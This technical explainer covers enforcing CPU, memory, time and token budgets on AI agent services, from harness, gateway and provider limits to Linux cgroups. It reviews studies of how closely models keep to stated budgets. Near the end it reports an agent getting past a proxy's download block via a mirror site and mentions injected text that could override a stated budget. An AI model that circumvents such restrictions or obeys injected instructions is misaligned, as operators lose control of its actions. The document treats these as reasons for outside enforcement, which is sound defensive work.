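# Enforcing compute, memory and time budgets for AI services in the execution environment

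## What a resource budget for an AI service is and where it can be enforced

An AI service is a program built around one or more AI models that takes a defined job and returns a result, such as a translated document or a repaired piece of code. A resource budget is a limit on what the service may use for that job: processor time, memory, elapsed time, text read and written by the model, and money. An operator can tell the model the limit and rely on it to comply. The operator can also enforce the limit through the systems around the model, such as the operating system, the server that relays requests to the model, or the provider's billing system. These systems can refuse, slow or stop the work regardless of what text the model produces.

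### Why anyone wants bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a growing collection of services instead of one all-purpose agent. The forum LessWrong summarizes a service as a system that delivers bounded results "using bounded resources in bounded time". A service can also be an agent, like the self-driving car in Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), which plans and acts within a limited task.

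The proposal responds to the worry that an advanced AI agent with almost any long-range goal has reason to gather resources and keep itself running, since both help with nearly everything. Even an agent whose only goal is to play the best possible chess could, in principle, turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this reasoning assumes a goal of indefinite scope and duration. However capable a system is, it gains nothing from acquiring a data centre if it only has to translate one sentence, and trying to acquire one would take effort away from the task. Developers who optimize a system for a bounded task and penalize resource use will therefore tend to remove off-task activity. In a later essay, Drexler contrasts the "time and budget constraints" on bounded tasks with the power seeking that open-ended goals may motivate.

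This seems right about incentives, but the bounds come from how people define tasks, from competition, and from optimization during development, and none of these stops a particular job that is running over budget. An agent told to make one test pass has a bounded task but may still use an unbounded amount of compute. Drexler lists the allocation of computing resources among the controls that developers can apply from outside, but somebody has to set those controls and something has to enforce them. He also warns that having them "precludes neither accidents nor abuse".

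Most people who set budgets today have more ordinary motives, one of which is to control cost. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, points out that an unattended agent has no natural limit on spending, so a coding loop can retry an unreliable test until morning and the owner learns of it from the invoice. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

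The other common reason for budgets is that services share machines. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran coding agents on 144 software tasks and found that memory peaked at 2 to 4 GB per task. If every job reserves its peak, a machine with 128 GB holds only 32 to 64 jobs, even though each needs that much for only a few seconds at a time. Operators therefore promise more memory than the machine has, and a burst in one job then uses memory promised to another. Resource shortages can cause mistakes as well as delays. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, describe an agent that requests ten processor cores to measure a program's speed but gets only six. The agent may mistake the shortage for a fault in the program and "fix" the wrong thing.

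### One job, step by step

For example, a user submits a repository with a failing test to a code-repair service, which has to change the code until the test passes.

The job begins in the harness, the ordinary program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness sends the model the instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. This input and the model's answer together make up one model call. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. The answer is either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running the test suite. The harness, rather than the model, runs the command, normally in a sandbox, a confined environment for unvetted code. When the command finishes, the harness appends the output to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends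 when an answer contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents the same cycle for Claude Code.

Because each call resends the history, token use grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the first prompt of a repair job has 5,000 tokens, and each round adds 1,000 more, half written by the model and half returned by the tool. The first call sends 5,000 tokens and the fortieth sends 44,000. Over forty calls, the service sends 980,000 tokens and receives 20,000, so almost all of the use is resent history. To reduce the effect, providers can reuse computation for an unchanged beginning of the prompt (caching), and a harness can replace a long history with a shorter one (compaction). Bolin describes both in Codex and notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before returning control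 to the user.

### Where the job uses resources

The loop's commands run inside the sandbox, where they use processor time, memory and disk. The model usually runs on the provider's machines, and the harness reaches it over the network.

Zheng and colleagues found that the agent's own software used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, while tool calls such as test runs and package installations temporarily raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, sometimes higher. In the 33 tasks where the model ran in the cloud, tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time, but 98.5% of the memory bursts occurred during them. The sandbox is mostly idle while the model generates an answer, and processor use in those tasks averaged about 13% of a single core.

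A limit on the sandbox therefore does not bound the model's computation. A harness that stays within a few hundred megabytes of memory can send million-token prompts all day, and the kernel that enforces its memory limit will register only some network traffic. The share of spending that a sandbox limit misses depends on the model. Li and colleagues calculated the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that sandbox processors and memory made up 16% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with the cheap GPT-6 Luna. Capping only the sandbox would have left between 26% and 84% of the spending uncapped. Capping only tokens would have left the sandbox's share uncapped, which was most of the spending with Luna.

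Some tools also run outside the sandbox. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other servers have to enforce their own restrictions, and the provider runs its web search on its own systems. If the repair service sends a large build to a tool on another server, the build's memory does not count against the sandbox's memory budget.

### Kinds of limit, and a budget to work with

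With a hard limit, the surrounding system refuses, slows or stops the work, whatever the model does. A soft limit, such as a line in the prompt or a warning email at 80% of the monthly budget, is stated or reported but does not itself stop or slow the work. Linux engineers use "soft" a little differently. Zheng and colleagues apply it to a memory threshold at which the kernel slows processes down without killing them. The model cannot avoid that slowing, so the threshold counts as a hard limit here, even though memory use can still climb past it.

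A rate limit caps use per unit of time, while a total budget caps all use by a job, account or system and does not refill. People confuse the two and end up allowing far more use than they intended. A rate limit caps total use only if the running time is also limited. For example, a limit of 100,000 tokens per minute permits 3 million tokens in half an hour and 144 million in a day.

The code-repair service gives each job the following budget. All the figures are invented.

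| Limit per job | What it restricts | Where the use happens | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 CPUs | processor time per second (a rate) | sandbox | operating system |
| 4 GiB of memory | amount held at any one moment | sandbox | operating system |
| 256 processes | number existing at any one moment | sandbox | operating system |
| 30 minutes | total time on the clock | the whole job | harness, or a supervising program outside it |
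| 1,000,000 tokens | total sent to and written by the model | provider's machines | harness, gateway or provider |
| 40 model calls | total number of calls | provider's machines | harness or gateway |

Assume also that the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no discount for caching, and that a token counts again each time the harness resends it. The forty-call job above then uses exactly its token budget and costs $2.16. A million tokens can cost from $2 to $10 depending on the mix of input and output, so the token limit determines the bill only to within a factor of five.

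The two-CPU limit caps the rate of use, and it caps the total (at 60 CPU-minutes) only because the job ends after 30 minutes. The memory and process limits cap use at any one moment, so a job can fill 4 GiB, release it and fill it again repeatedly. None of the six limits covers disk space, so a job could stay within all of them and still fill the disk. A real deployment should add a disk limit.

Actual budgets vary with the work. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which tests defences against attacks that make agents waste resources, allows each run 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds, with 120 seconds for any single tool. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents much longer assignments, with 10 hours and 5 million tokens each. Its token count is weighted, so an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and a cached input token counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. Two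 budgets of a million tokens may therefore permit quite different amounts of work under different counting rules.

### Five places for a limit

The nearest place to set a budget is the model itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives the model a token allowance for a whole task, so that it can pace itself and finish with a summary instead of breaking off mid-action. This is a soft limit. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers' models, labels the setting "Advisory" in its documentation and says it is not enforced as a hard cap.

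The harness can enforce a hard budget. Docker's *Budget* documents limits on money, tokens and working time for a run of its agent software. A run that crosses a limit stops with a message naming that limit. Each limit applies only if the user sets it, and none is set by default. A harness may also miss some usage, because it most easily counts the iterations of its own loop, and programs that the agent writes and runs may call a model too. *Agent in a Bottle* allows such calls and counts them against the same token budget.

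A gateway handles such calls better. It is a separate server that every model and tool call must pass through, and it counts the calls and can refuse them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, uses a proxy that counts every request and its output tokens, and a guard that counts every tool call reaching the test environment. Both count actual requests, not the iterations that the agent's software reports. A gateway can be added without rewriting the harness. Li and colleagues only had to change the address where the harness sends its model calls, and their proxy could then hold back an answer containing a demanding tool call until the machine had room for it. These controls work only if every call has to go through the gateway, and a program with a network connection and its own key can bypass it.

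The operating system controls the processes that run in the sandbox. Linux uses control groups, or cgroups, to count and limit the resources used by a set of processes, but it does not count tokens.

The last enforcement point is the provider, which runs the model and bills the customer. In the session budget that Avilla describes, the developer sets a maximum cost when creating a session. Anthropic's platform adds up the token cost of every thread in the session and pauses the session when the budget runs out. A provider can count everything it sells, including calls that bypassed the customer's gateway, but it cannot measure the processes in a sandbox that the customer runs.

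None of these places can enforce all six limits of the code-repair service. The operating system can enforce the first three, but only a component that handles model calls can enforce the token limit.

### Before, during or after the use

A limit can act at three moments, and the choice decides how far use may run past the ceiling, a quantity engineers call overshoot.

A gateway can enforce a budget beforehand by refusing work that would exceed it. Suppose a repair job has used 990,000 tokens and its next call would send 44,000, which would put it over budget. The gateway refuses the call, as the proxy in *AGIBenchmark* does. Nobody knows in advance how long the model's answer will be, so a careful gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use and returns the unused ones afterwards.

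Limits enforced during use suit resources that the system can meter continuously. The kernel can refuse a process's request for more memory immediately, and a timer can kill a test run after two minutes. However, these limits can stop work before it is finished. Zheng and colleagues note that when the kernel kills an agent's container for exceeding its memory limit, the agent loses the context it has built up and has to restart from scratch.

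Enforcing a budget afterwards means adding up what the job has used and stopping the next step if the total is too high. This is the easiest method to build, but it always allows some overshoot. A harness that only checks whether the job has passed 1,000,000 tokens will let the 44,000-token call through at 990,000, and the job will end at least 34,000 tokens over. If several calls run at once, each can pass the same check before the harness has counted the tokens used by any of them.

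For some tool calls, overshoot matters less than what the call does. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design for a software layer that runs agents and charges their use to hierarchical budgets. The layer checks and reserves budget before a call and settles the account afterward. The paper acknowledges that if the accounting fails after a call has changed something in the outside world, the ledger cannot reverse the change. The budget also limits only how much otherwise allowed work may run, and does not authorize any of it. A command that deletes a production database may take a fraction of a second and almost no memory, so none of the limits in the table would stop it.

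## Deciding what to tell the model and what to enforce outside it

An operator can state the repair service's limits in one sentence, and a model told that it has ten calls left can stop exploring and finish the patch. How much the operator can rely on that sentence depends on how closely models keep to a stated budget, and on whether stating the budget helps them work within a limit that another system enforces.

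### Ways of making a model keep to a budget

The oldest method is to state the budget in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a word problem to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of only 10. They called this rebound "token elasticity" and explained that a model which cannot meet a tight limit falls back on its usual length. Reasonable budgets did save tokens. Their method, TALE, has the model estimate a budget for each question and then answer under it, which cut token use by 67% on average and lowered accuracy by less than 3%.

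Some newer models still follow limits stated in the prompt only loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens when asked to think for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same at every budget. The model seems to have a usual reasoning length for each problem, and the number in the prompt shifts that length only partway toward the requested one.

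Training can help a model stay near a token budget. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict a budget from a problem's difficulty and earns a reward for keeping its answer near that budget. This may save tokens, but an operator cannot use the budget as a limit because the model sets it.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, trained models to follow a number that somebody else picks. While the model writes, the software running it inserts a special marker (a control token) at each eighth of the budget, so the model can see how much is left. Training starts with worked examples that contain the markers. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from their scores. For an answer of length L and a budget B, the length part of the score is

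1 − γ((B − L)/B)², or zero if that is negative,

where γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for longer ones. An answer that leaves a quarter of the budget unused therefore loses a sixteenth of the length score, and an answer that runs a quarter over loses all of it.

After training to stay within a token limit, the smaller of Wen and colleagues' two models, with 1.5 billion parameters, finished within 10,000 tokens on 97.2% of 500 mathematics problems, but within 2,000 tokens on only 79.8%. Wen and colleagues also enforced the limit in software, which cut off the reasoning at the budget, added a heading for the final answer and allowed 50 more tokens.

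*SubTokenTest* (2026) holds a model's reasoning to an exact, chosen length using only a controller outside the model. If the model is about to end its reasoning early, the controller inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue, and if the reasoning runs long, the controller cuts it off.

Anthropic's task budgets, described in the first section, cover whole jobs and use a countdown similar to the BudgetThinker markers. The server shows the model how many tokens remain and updates the figure as the model thinks, calls tools and reads their results. According to the documentation, the model may exceed the budget when stopping midway would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic recommends also setting `max_tokens`, which cuts off the answer to a single request. This limits a whole job only if something also limits the number of requests.

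The countdown also counts tokens differently from the repair service's limit. It counts each piece of text once, while the limit counts history again each time it is resent. The forty-call job from the first section, which used up the service's 1,000,000 tokens, therefore uses only about 40,000 by the countdown's count. If an operator set both to 1,000,000, the gateway would refuse calls while the countdown still showed the model about 960,000 tokens remaining. For this job, the countdown should start at about 40,000.

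### How closely models keep to a stated budget

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of stating a limit from the effect of enforcing it. Their agent repaired short Python programs, and after each attempt it was told only how many hidden tests had passed. The main cap, 1,532 tokens, allowed about two attempts. They ran 136 tasks four times each under five conditions. Because any extra sentence in a prompt might change a model's behaviour, one condition was a placebo whose prompt contained an irrelevant sentence about as long as the budget sentence.

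| Condition | Cap stated | Cap enforced | Runs that solved the task | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | no | no | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Stated only | yes | no | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced silently | no | yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Enforced, with irrelevant sentence | no | yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Stated and enforced | yes | yes | 57.9% | 609 |

When the prompt stated the cap and nothing enforced it, runs used six times the cap on average. Of the 544 runs, 121 reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. These account for most of the total, so the other runs must have been short. With no budget in the prompt, 136 runs hit the ceiling, so stating the cap did little to prevent the runaway jobs that a budget is mainly meant to stop.

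Enforcement did stop them, but it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Announcing the enforced cap did no better than the irrelevant sentence. The result was 2.8 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better. A reminder of the remaining tokens at every turn made no real difference either (58.0%, against 58.7% for a neutral reminder). The main model was an open coding model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to run on ordinary processors, and a leading commercial model might follow such instructions better.

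However, stronger models do overrun much larger budgets. *Agent in a Bottle* tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on workloads of millions of items. The prompt warned that the harness would stop the run when its tokens or time ran out, and tools reported what remained of each. The harness still stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required output file. The agents chose to end the other 39 runs themselves, so no run reached the ten-hour limit. In one of the stopped runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning about "keeping an eye on the budget". It then launched a script to label thousands of samples through model calls, and soon ran out of tokens.

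A model can also finish under budget despite budgeting badly. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused because it treated the first 49 lines of a file as the whole workload.

Models also misjudge how much they still need to finish a job. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it. At every step, the study asked the model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to say that the job had become impossible. The jobs were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching the web, repairing real software, and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on dollars, weeks and storage space.

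On all four kinds of job, all five models underestimated how much of the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it, which gave them little reason to wrap up. In the warehouse job, which had budgets for money, time and space, the true figure fell within the model's estimated range 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that ended in failure, models still rated the job feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

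These estimates can still be useful to the harness. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model called the job impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The model's judgement would trigger the stop, and the harness would carry it out. An operator would still need a fixed limit for failing jobs that the model keeps calling feasible.

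### What a model can do with the information

The case for telling the model its budget is stronger when it must spread that budget over many steps. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents an enforced limit on searches and page visits. After each tool result, a display called Budget Tracker showed how many of each the agent had used and had left. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, the display raised accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 10.3% to 12.8%. Without the display, the same agent needed a limit of 100 of each to reach 12.6%, and cost more. At the limit of 100, the display added between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points across three models and three question sets.

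The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which plans around the remaining calls. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against the question, then decides whether to pursue the lead or switch to another based on the remaining budget. It scored 24.6% on the research questions, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent with the same limits.

The display led the agents to use more of their budget. At the limit of ten, it raised the average number of searches from 7.87 to 8.48 and the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Agents without it tended to give up before using all their calls, and the display encouraged agents to continue. This is useful when the operator is happy for the budget to be spent, but it is a reason not to tell the model about an emergency ceiling set far above normal use.

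The repair agents of Nabi and colleagues may not have benefited as the search agents did because two attempts leave almost nothing to plan. Nabi and colleagues also point out that an agent can count its remaining calls exactly but has to guess how many tokens its next step will take. However, the evidence for the display is weaker than it looks, because the comparison agents received no extra text. In the repair experiment, the irrelevant sentence alone raised success by 7.2 points over silent enforcement, so some of the display's smaller gain may have nothing to do with budgets. The gain from BATS is too large to dismiss on those grounds, though BATS also adds planning and answer-checking.

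A model that finishes in time also avoids losing work, the main drawback of a hard stop. *Agent in a Bottle* includes a second attempt at the 21 stopped runs, with the budget still stated but the stop disabled. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting machine-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for extracting facts from product listings rose from 0.184 to 0.386, but it gained only 0.074 on another task. The extra tokens presumably explain part of these gains, but some of the stopped agents were clearly on the way to a good result.

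### The code-review experiment

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports a result that seems to favor hard caps. One agent wrote Python code, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The two agents worked on 70 programming problems, once with a "contract" and once without. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and they received budget prompts and running updates on their use. Without the contract, they had no token limit or budget text, and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens with the contract and 34,606 without it. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it (p = 0.13).

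The 50,000-token cap cannot explain the saving, because no contracted run came close enough to be stopped by it. The cap was 14 times the average of the contracted runs and well above the average of even the unlimited ones. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for the contracted runs (a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens), and a single run above roughly 30,000 tokens, out of 70, would have pushed the variance higher than that. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the budget prompts, or both. The experiment cannot separate their effects because it changed everything at once.

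It does not show that the contract left success unharmed either. The percentages correspond to 37 problems solved with the contract and 42 without it. A p-value of 0.13 means that if the contract made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 13% of such experiments. That is too weak to establish a loss, but the plausible range calculated from the p-value, from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2, is too wide to establish equality. To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the plausible range falls within that margin. Nabi and colleagues did this for the announced cap, with a margin of 10 points.

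Ye and Tan do show that the contract as a whole made resource use far more predictable, with 525 times lower variance. An operator who mostly fears the occasional enormous job therefore has some reason to copy it. They describe the prompts themselves as best-effort and rely on an outside monitor to halt work that breaches a limit.

### When telling the model is not enough

The overruns described so far look like mistakes, which are probably the usual reason a stated budget fails. An attacker can also mislead the model by placing text in a web page or tool result, either claiming that the operator has raised the budget or instructing the agent to do a long, pointless task. This text may override a budget stated in the prompt, but a gateway that counts tokens enforces the same limit whatever the model reads.

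A model may also put its task ahead of a restriction it has understood. In *Agent in a Bottle*, a proxy blocked downloads that would reveal the benchmark's answers and returned a message ending "Do not attempt to circumvent." In one run, GLM 5.3 Flash found the usual site blocked and used a mirror site to download a detector trained partly on the benchmark's data. An audit caught this, and the researchers repeated the run with a longer blocklist. The restriction was on access rather than resource use, but a model that works around one stated rule may well work around another. The case also shows that careless enforcement can fail, since the proxy blocked only the addresses on its list.

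### A rule for choosing

An operator should enforce a limit outside the model whenever an overrun would do more harm than the operator can accept. It makes sense to tell the model the limit as well if the model can act on it, either because it has to spread the budget over many steps or because it needs a few calls at the end to leave its work in order. A limit can go in the prompt alone when an overrun does no real harm, as with the preferred length of a summary. Emergency ceilings that normal jobs never approach, such as a cap on the whole account, are better enforced without telling the model.

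For the repair service, this means enforcing all six limits and telling the model about the 40 calls, the 30 minutes and the tokens, with the token figure in the units the model's countdown uses. Memory can work in a similar way. The agent declares how much a command will need, and the operating system holds the command to a limit. To choose a token figure, Anthropic recommends running a sample of jobs without one and starting from the 99th percentile of their use. It also advises setting the figure once per job, because changing it with every request prevents the provider from reusing cached computation.

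The limit stated to the model can be set slightly below the enforced one, for example at 36 calls instead of 40, so that a small overrun does not lose the user's patch. The evidence for this is thin. When Nabi and colleagues told the agent its cap minus a 512-token reserve, the success rate hardly changed (58.7%, against 57.9% with the full cap), though with only two attempts the agent had little opportunity to act on the lower figure. It is safer to have the harness save the changed files after every round, so that a hard stop leaves the user with the latest version even if the model planned badly.

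## Setting CPU, memory and process limits in the operating system

Linux can enforce three of the repair service's limits: 2 CPUs, 4 GiB of memory and 256 processes. An older mechanism, `setrlimit`, limits one process at a time, while a newer one, control groups, limits a set of processes together. The service mainly uses control groups because an agent's commands often start other programs.

### Why limits on single processes fall short

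A process is a running program with its own memory. Before the harness starts a command, it can call `setrlimit` to cap the process's address space, its processor time in seconds, or the size of any file it writes. Each cap has a soft and a hard value. The kernel enforces the soft value, but the process may raise it as far as the hard value, so the harness has to lower both.

A new process inherits its parent's limits, according to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, but its usage is counted separately. If the harness caps address space at 4 GiB and runs a test runner that starts eight workers, each of the nine processes may take 4 GiB, so the job can reach 36 GiB. The kernel also starts each new process's CPU-time count at zero, so a script that runs a thousand commands of 50 CPU-seconds each uses almost 14 CPU-hours under a 60-second cap.

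The address-space cap counts the addresses a program has reserved. Some programs reserve far more than they use, so a 4 GiB cap can stop one that would have fitted in 500 MB of real memory. A separate cap on real memory exists, but it has no effect on current kernels. The cap on the number of processes counts everything running under the same user account, so two jobs under one account count toward each other's limits. The kernel does not enforce this cap for root, the administrator account, which is the default user in many containers.

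Per-process limits are still useful as a second line of defence. The processor-time cap limits the total processor time that one process can use. At the soft value, the kernel sends a signal that the program can catch to save its work, and at the hard value, the kernel kills the program. A program that hits the address-space cap normally gets an error it can handle, which is less disruptive than how control groups enforce their memory limits.

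### One limit for a whole job

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation of the feature, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the group of the process that created it. The test runner's eight workers are therefore in the same group as the runner, and the kernel adds up the resources all nine use. An operator sets a limit by writing a number to a file in the group's directory.

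The repair service could use this tree on each machine:

```
repair            64 GiB for all jobs together
└─ job-17         4 GiB, 2 CPUs, 256 processes
   ├─ harness
   └─ tools       3.5 GiB
      ├─ call-1
      └─ call-2
```

A group can tighten the limits set by its parent but cannot loosen them. An operator can let a job create and manage groups below its own, and still, in Heo's words, "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent". But the job must not have write access to the files that hold its own limits, or it could raise them. The harness sits in a group of its own because Linux does not let a group hold processes directly while it divides memory among child groups.

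A job's memory limit caps what it can use but doesn't guarantee that much will be available, because the children's limits may add up to more than the parent's. For example, twenty jobs limited to 4 GiB each have a combined limit of 80 GiB, while the service's group is limited to 64 GiB. If the jobs reach 64 GiB together, the kernel may kill a process in a job that was well within its own limit.

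### Processor time

The file `cpu.max` holds a quota and a period, both in microseconds. For a limit of 2 CPUs, the operator writes `200000 100000`, which allows the group 200 milliseconds (ms) of processor time in every 100 ms of elapsed time.

Suppose the test suite runs eight busy threads, strands of work that can each occupy a processor core, on eight free cores. Together they use 8 ms of processor time per millisecond, so they use up the 200 ms quota in 200 / 8 = 25 ms. The kernel then stops all eight for the remaining 75 ms of the period. The quota resets when the next period starts. A calculation that needs 400 ms of processor time would take 50 ms without the limit. With it, the threads run for 25 ms, wait for 75 ms and run for another 25 ms, so the calculation takes 125 ms. Much longer calculations take about four times as long as they would without the limit.

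The rate limit never ends the job, however. Control groups have no setting for total processor time, but they keep a running total in the file `cpu.stat`, which a supervising program can read. If the supervisor checks every second and kills the group once the total passes 20 CPU-minutes, the job overshoots by about 2 CPU-seconds, because the rate limit caps its use between checks.

The pauses can also cause confusing failures. A test that expects a reply within 50 ms may fail because of a 75 ms pause, and the agent may then look for a bug that does not exist. The setting `20000 10000` gives the same average over a shorter period, with pauses of 7.5 ms. The harness can also report the throttling figures from `cpu.stat` with the test results, which may help the model find the real cause.

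Many test runners start one worker for each core on the machine, even when a quota limits the job's CPU time. On a 64-core machine, 64 busy workers would use up the quota in about 3 ms and then wait for the remaining 97 ms of the period. All 64 would also take up memory. The operator can set the number of workers explicitly or confine the job to two particular cores with another control group setting, `cpuset.cpus`.

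Processes can slightly exceed the quota in a single period, because the kernel hands it out to the cores in small slices and a core can keep a little of an unused slice for a later period. The Linux kernel's *CFS Bandwidth Control* puts the possible excess at about 1 ms per core. With eight cores, a 200 ms quota could become 208 ms in one period, but average use over a longer stretch stays within the quota. More seriously, `cpu.max` does not apply to processes with real-time priority, which Linux schedules separately. A sandbox should therefore not give the agent's commands the privilege to request that priority.

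### Memory

The kernel counts the memory that a group's programs use, the file contents it has cached for them, and some kernel data, including network buffers. Heo calls this accounting "not completely water-tight" but says it covers all major uses.

When a group's memory use exceeds the first of two thresholds, `memory.high`, the kernel slows the group's processes without killing them and tries hard to recover memory, for example by discarding cached files. Heo recommends this setting when another program watches the group and can respond by granting more memory or ending the work.

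When a group reaches the second threshold, `memory.max`, the kernel again tries to recover memory. If it cannot, its out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in the group, even if the machine has free memory elsewhere. In most cases the program receives no error that it could handle.

Killing one process can leave a job in a bad state. For example, if the kernel kills one of eight test workers, the runner may wait indefinitely for its result. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill all the processes in the group together. In the tree above, this setting belongs on the group for each tool call. On the whole job's group, it could kill the harness along with the tests.

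The kernel can move memory that programs are not using to disk space called swap, which has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`. Swap use is unlimited by default, so on a machine with swap, a job with a 4 GiB memory limit can hold more than 4 GiB of data, though it may run slowly. Setting `memory.swap.max` to zero prevents this.

Heo says a job's memory use may exceed `memory.max` only "temporarily" and in certain circumstances. *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, is less strict and says a container may exceed its memory limit without being killed at once. Kubernetes relies on the same kernel mechanism on Linux, so Heo's account is probably the better guide to what happens. Under either account, an operator should leave some memory on the machine unassigned.

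### Processes and disk traffic

The `pids.max` setting limits how many processes a group may contain at once. It exists because a program that keeps copying itself can use up the machine's process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. At the limit, the kernel refuses to create another process and returns an error.

Linux also counts threads toward the process limit, so the 64 test workers from the earlier example would reach the limit of 256 with four threads each. An agent that gets the resulting error, "Resource temporarily unavailable", may well retry the same command, so the harness should report the cause.

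For disks, `io.max` limits the bytes or operations per second on a given device. The kernel delays requests above the rate, though it allows short bursts. `io.max` does not limit disk space, so a job held to 50 MB per second can still write 90 GB in its 30 minutes. The `setrlimit` cap on file size does not limit total space either, because a job can write many files. The service needs a storage quota, or a separate disk of fixed size for each job.

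Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can attribute those later writes to the right group only on certain file systems, including ext4, btrfs and xfs. On others, it attributes them to the root of the tree, so the job's limit doesn't apply to them.

### Container and Kubernetes settings

Few operators write to these files themselves. A container runtime such as Docker's creates the groups and writes the limits from its own options.

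| Limit | Control group setting | Docker option | Kubernetes setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 CPUs | `cpu.max` | `--cpus=2` | CPU limit of `2` |
| 4 GiB of memory | `memory.max` | `--memory=4g` | memory limit of `4Gi` |
| slowing before the memory limit | `memory.high` | none | optional Memory QoS feature |
| 256 processes and threads | `pids.max` | `--pids-limit=256` | set on each machine, for every pod |
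| disk traffic | `io.max` | `--device-write-bps` and similar | no built-in setting |

A pod is a set of containers that Kubernetes places on a machine together. Each container can have a request as well as a limit. Kubernetes uses the requests to decide where a pod fits, and the kernel enforces the limits. If an operator sets a limit and no request, Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request. A repair job with a 4 GiB memory limit and no request reserves 4 GiB for as long as it runs, even if it needs that much for only two seconds. With a request of 512 MiB, eight times as many jobs fit on the machine. But if the machine runs short of memory, Kubernetes is likely to evict pods that are using more than they requested.

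It is also easy to get the units wrong. In Kubernetes, `m` means a thousandth, so a CPU limit of `400m` is 0.4 cores, but a memory limit of `400m` is 0.4 bytes.

The optional Memory QoS feature ("quality of service") calculates `memory.high` from the request and the limit. Ignoring rounding, the formula in Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021) is

memory.high = request + factor × (limit − request).

With a memory request of 1 GiB, a limit of 4 GiB and a factor of 0.9, the kernel starts slowing the container at 3.7 GiB. Kubernetes does not set `memory.high` where the request equals the limit. The feature can also protect a pod's requested memory from being taken back when the machine runs short of memory. According to the version 1.36 announcement (Kubernetes, 2026), this protection is absolute for pods whose requests equal their limits and best-effort for pods that may use more than they request.

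Any job that the kernel can slow down also needs a time limit, because it can stall without ever being killed. This happened in tests of Kubernetes's Memory QoS feature for version 1.28. Programs that rapidly allocated memory reached `memory.high` and stayed there indefinitely. They used up memory as fast as the kernel recovered it, so they neither made progress nor reached the limit at which the kernel would have killed them. Kubernetes withdrew its plan to promote the feature. Linux has had a fix since version 5.9, released in 2020, but the plan for Kubernetes 1.37 still leaves `memory.high` unset unless the operator chooses a factor.

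### Choosing a memory limit

Memory limits are much harder to set for coding agents than for ordinary web services. A web service uses roughly the same memory from one hour to the next, so an operator can measure it and add a margin. Zheng and colleagues ran coding tasks with two models, and in the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB within a second.

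Setting the memory limit at that run's peak would leave about 93% of it unused on average. A limit of 528 MB, twice the average, would kill the job at its first large test run. When a job is killed, the agent loses its context, and both the container and the agent must start again (startup accounted for 31% to 48% of task time). The second attempt may also follow a quite different path.

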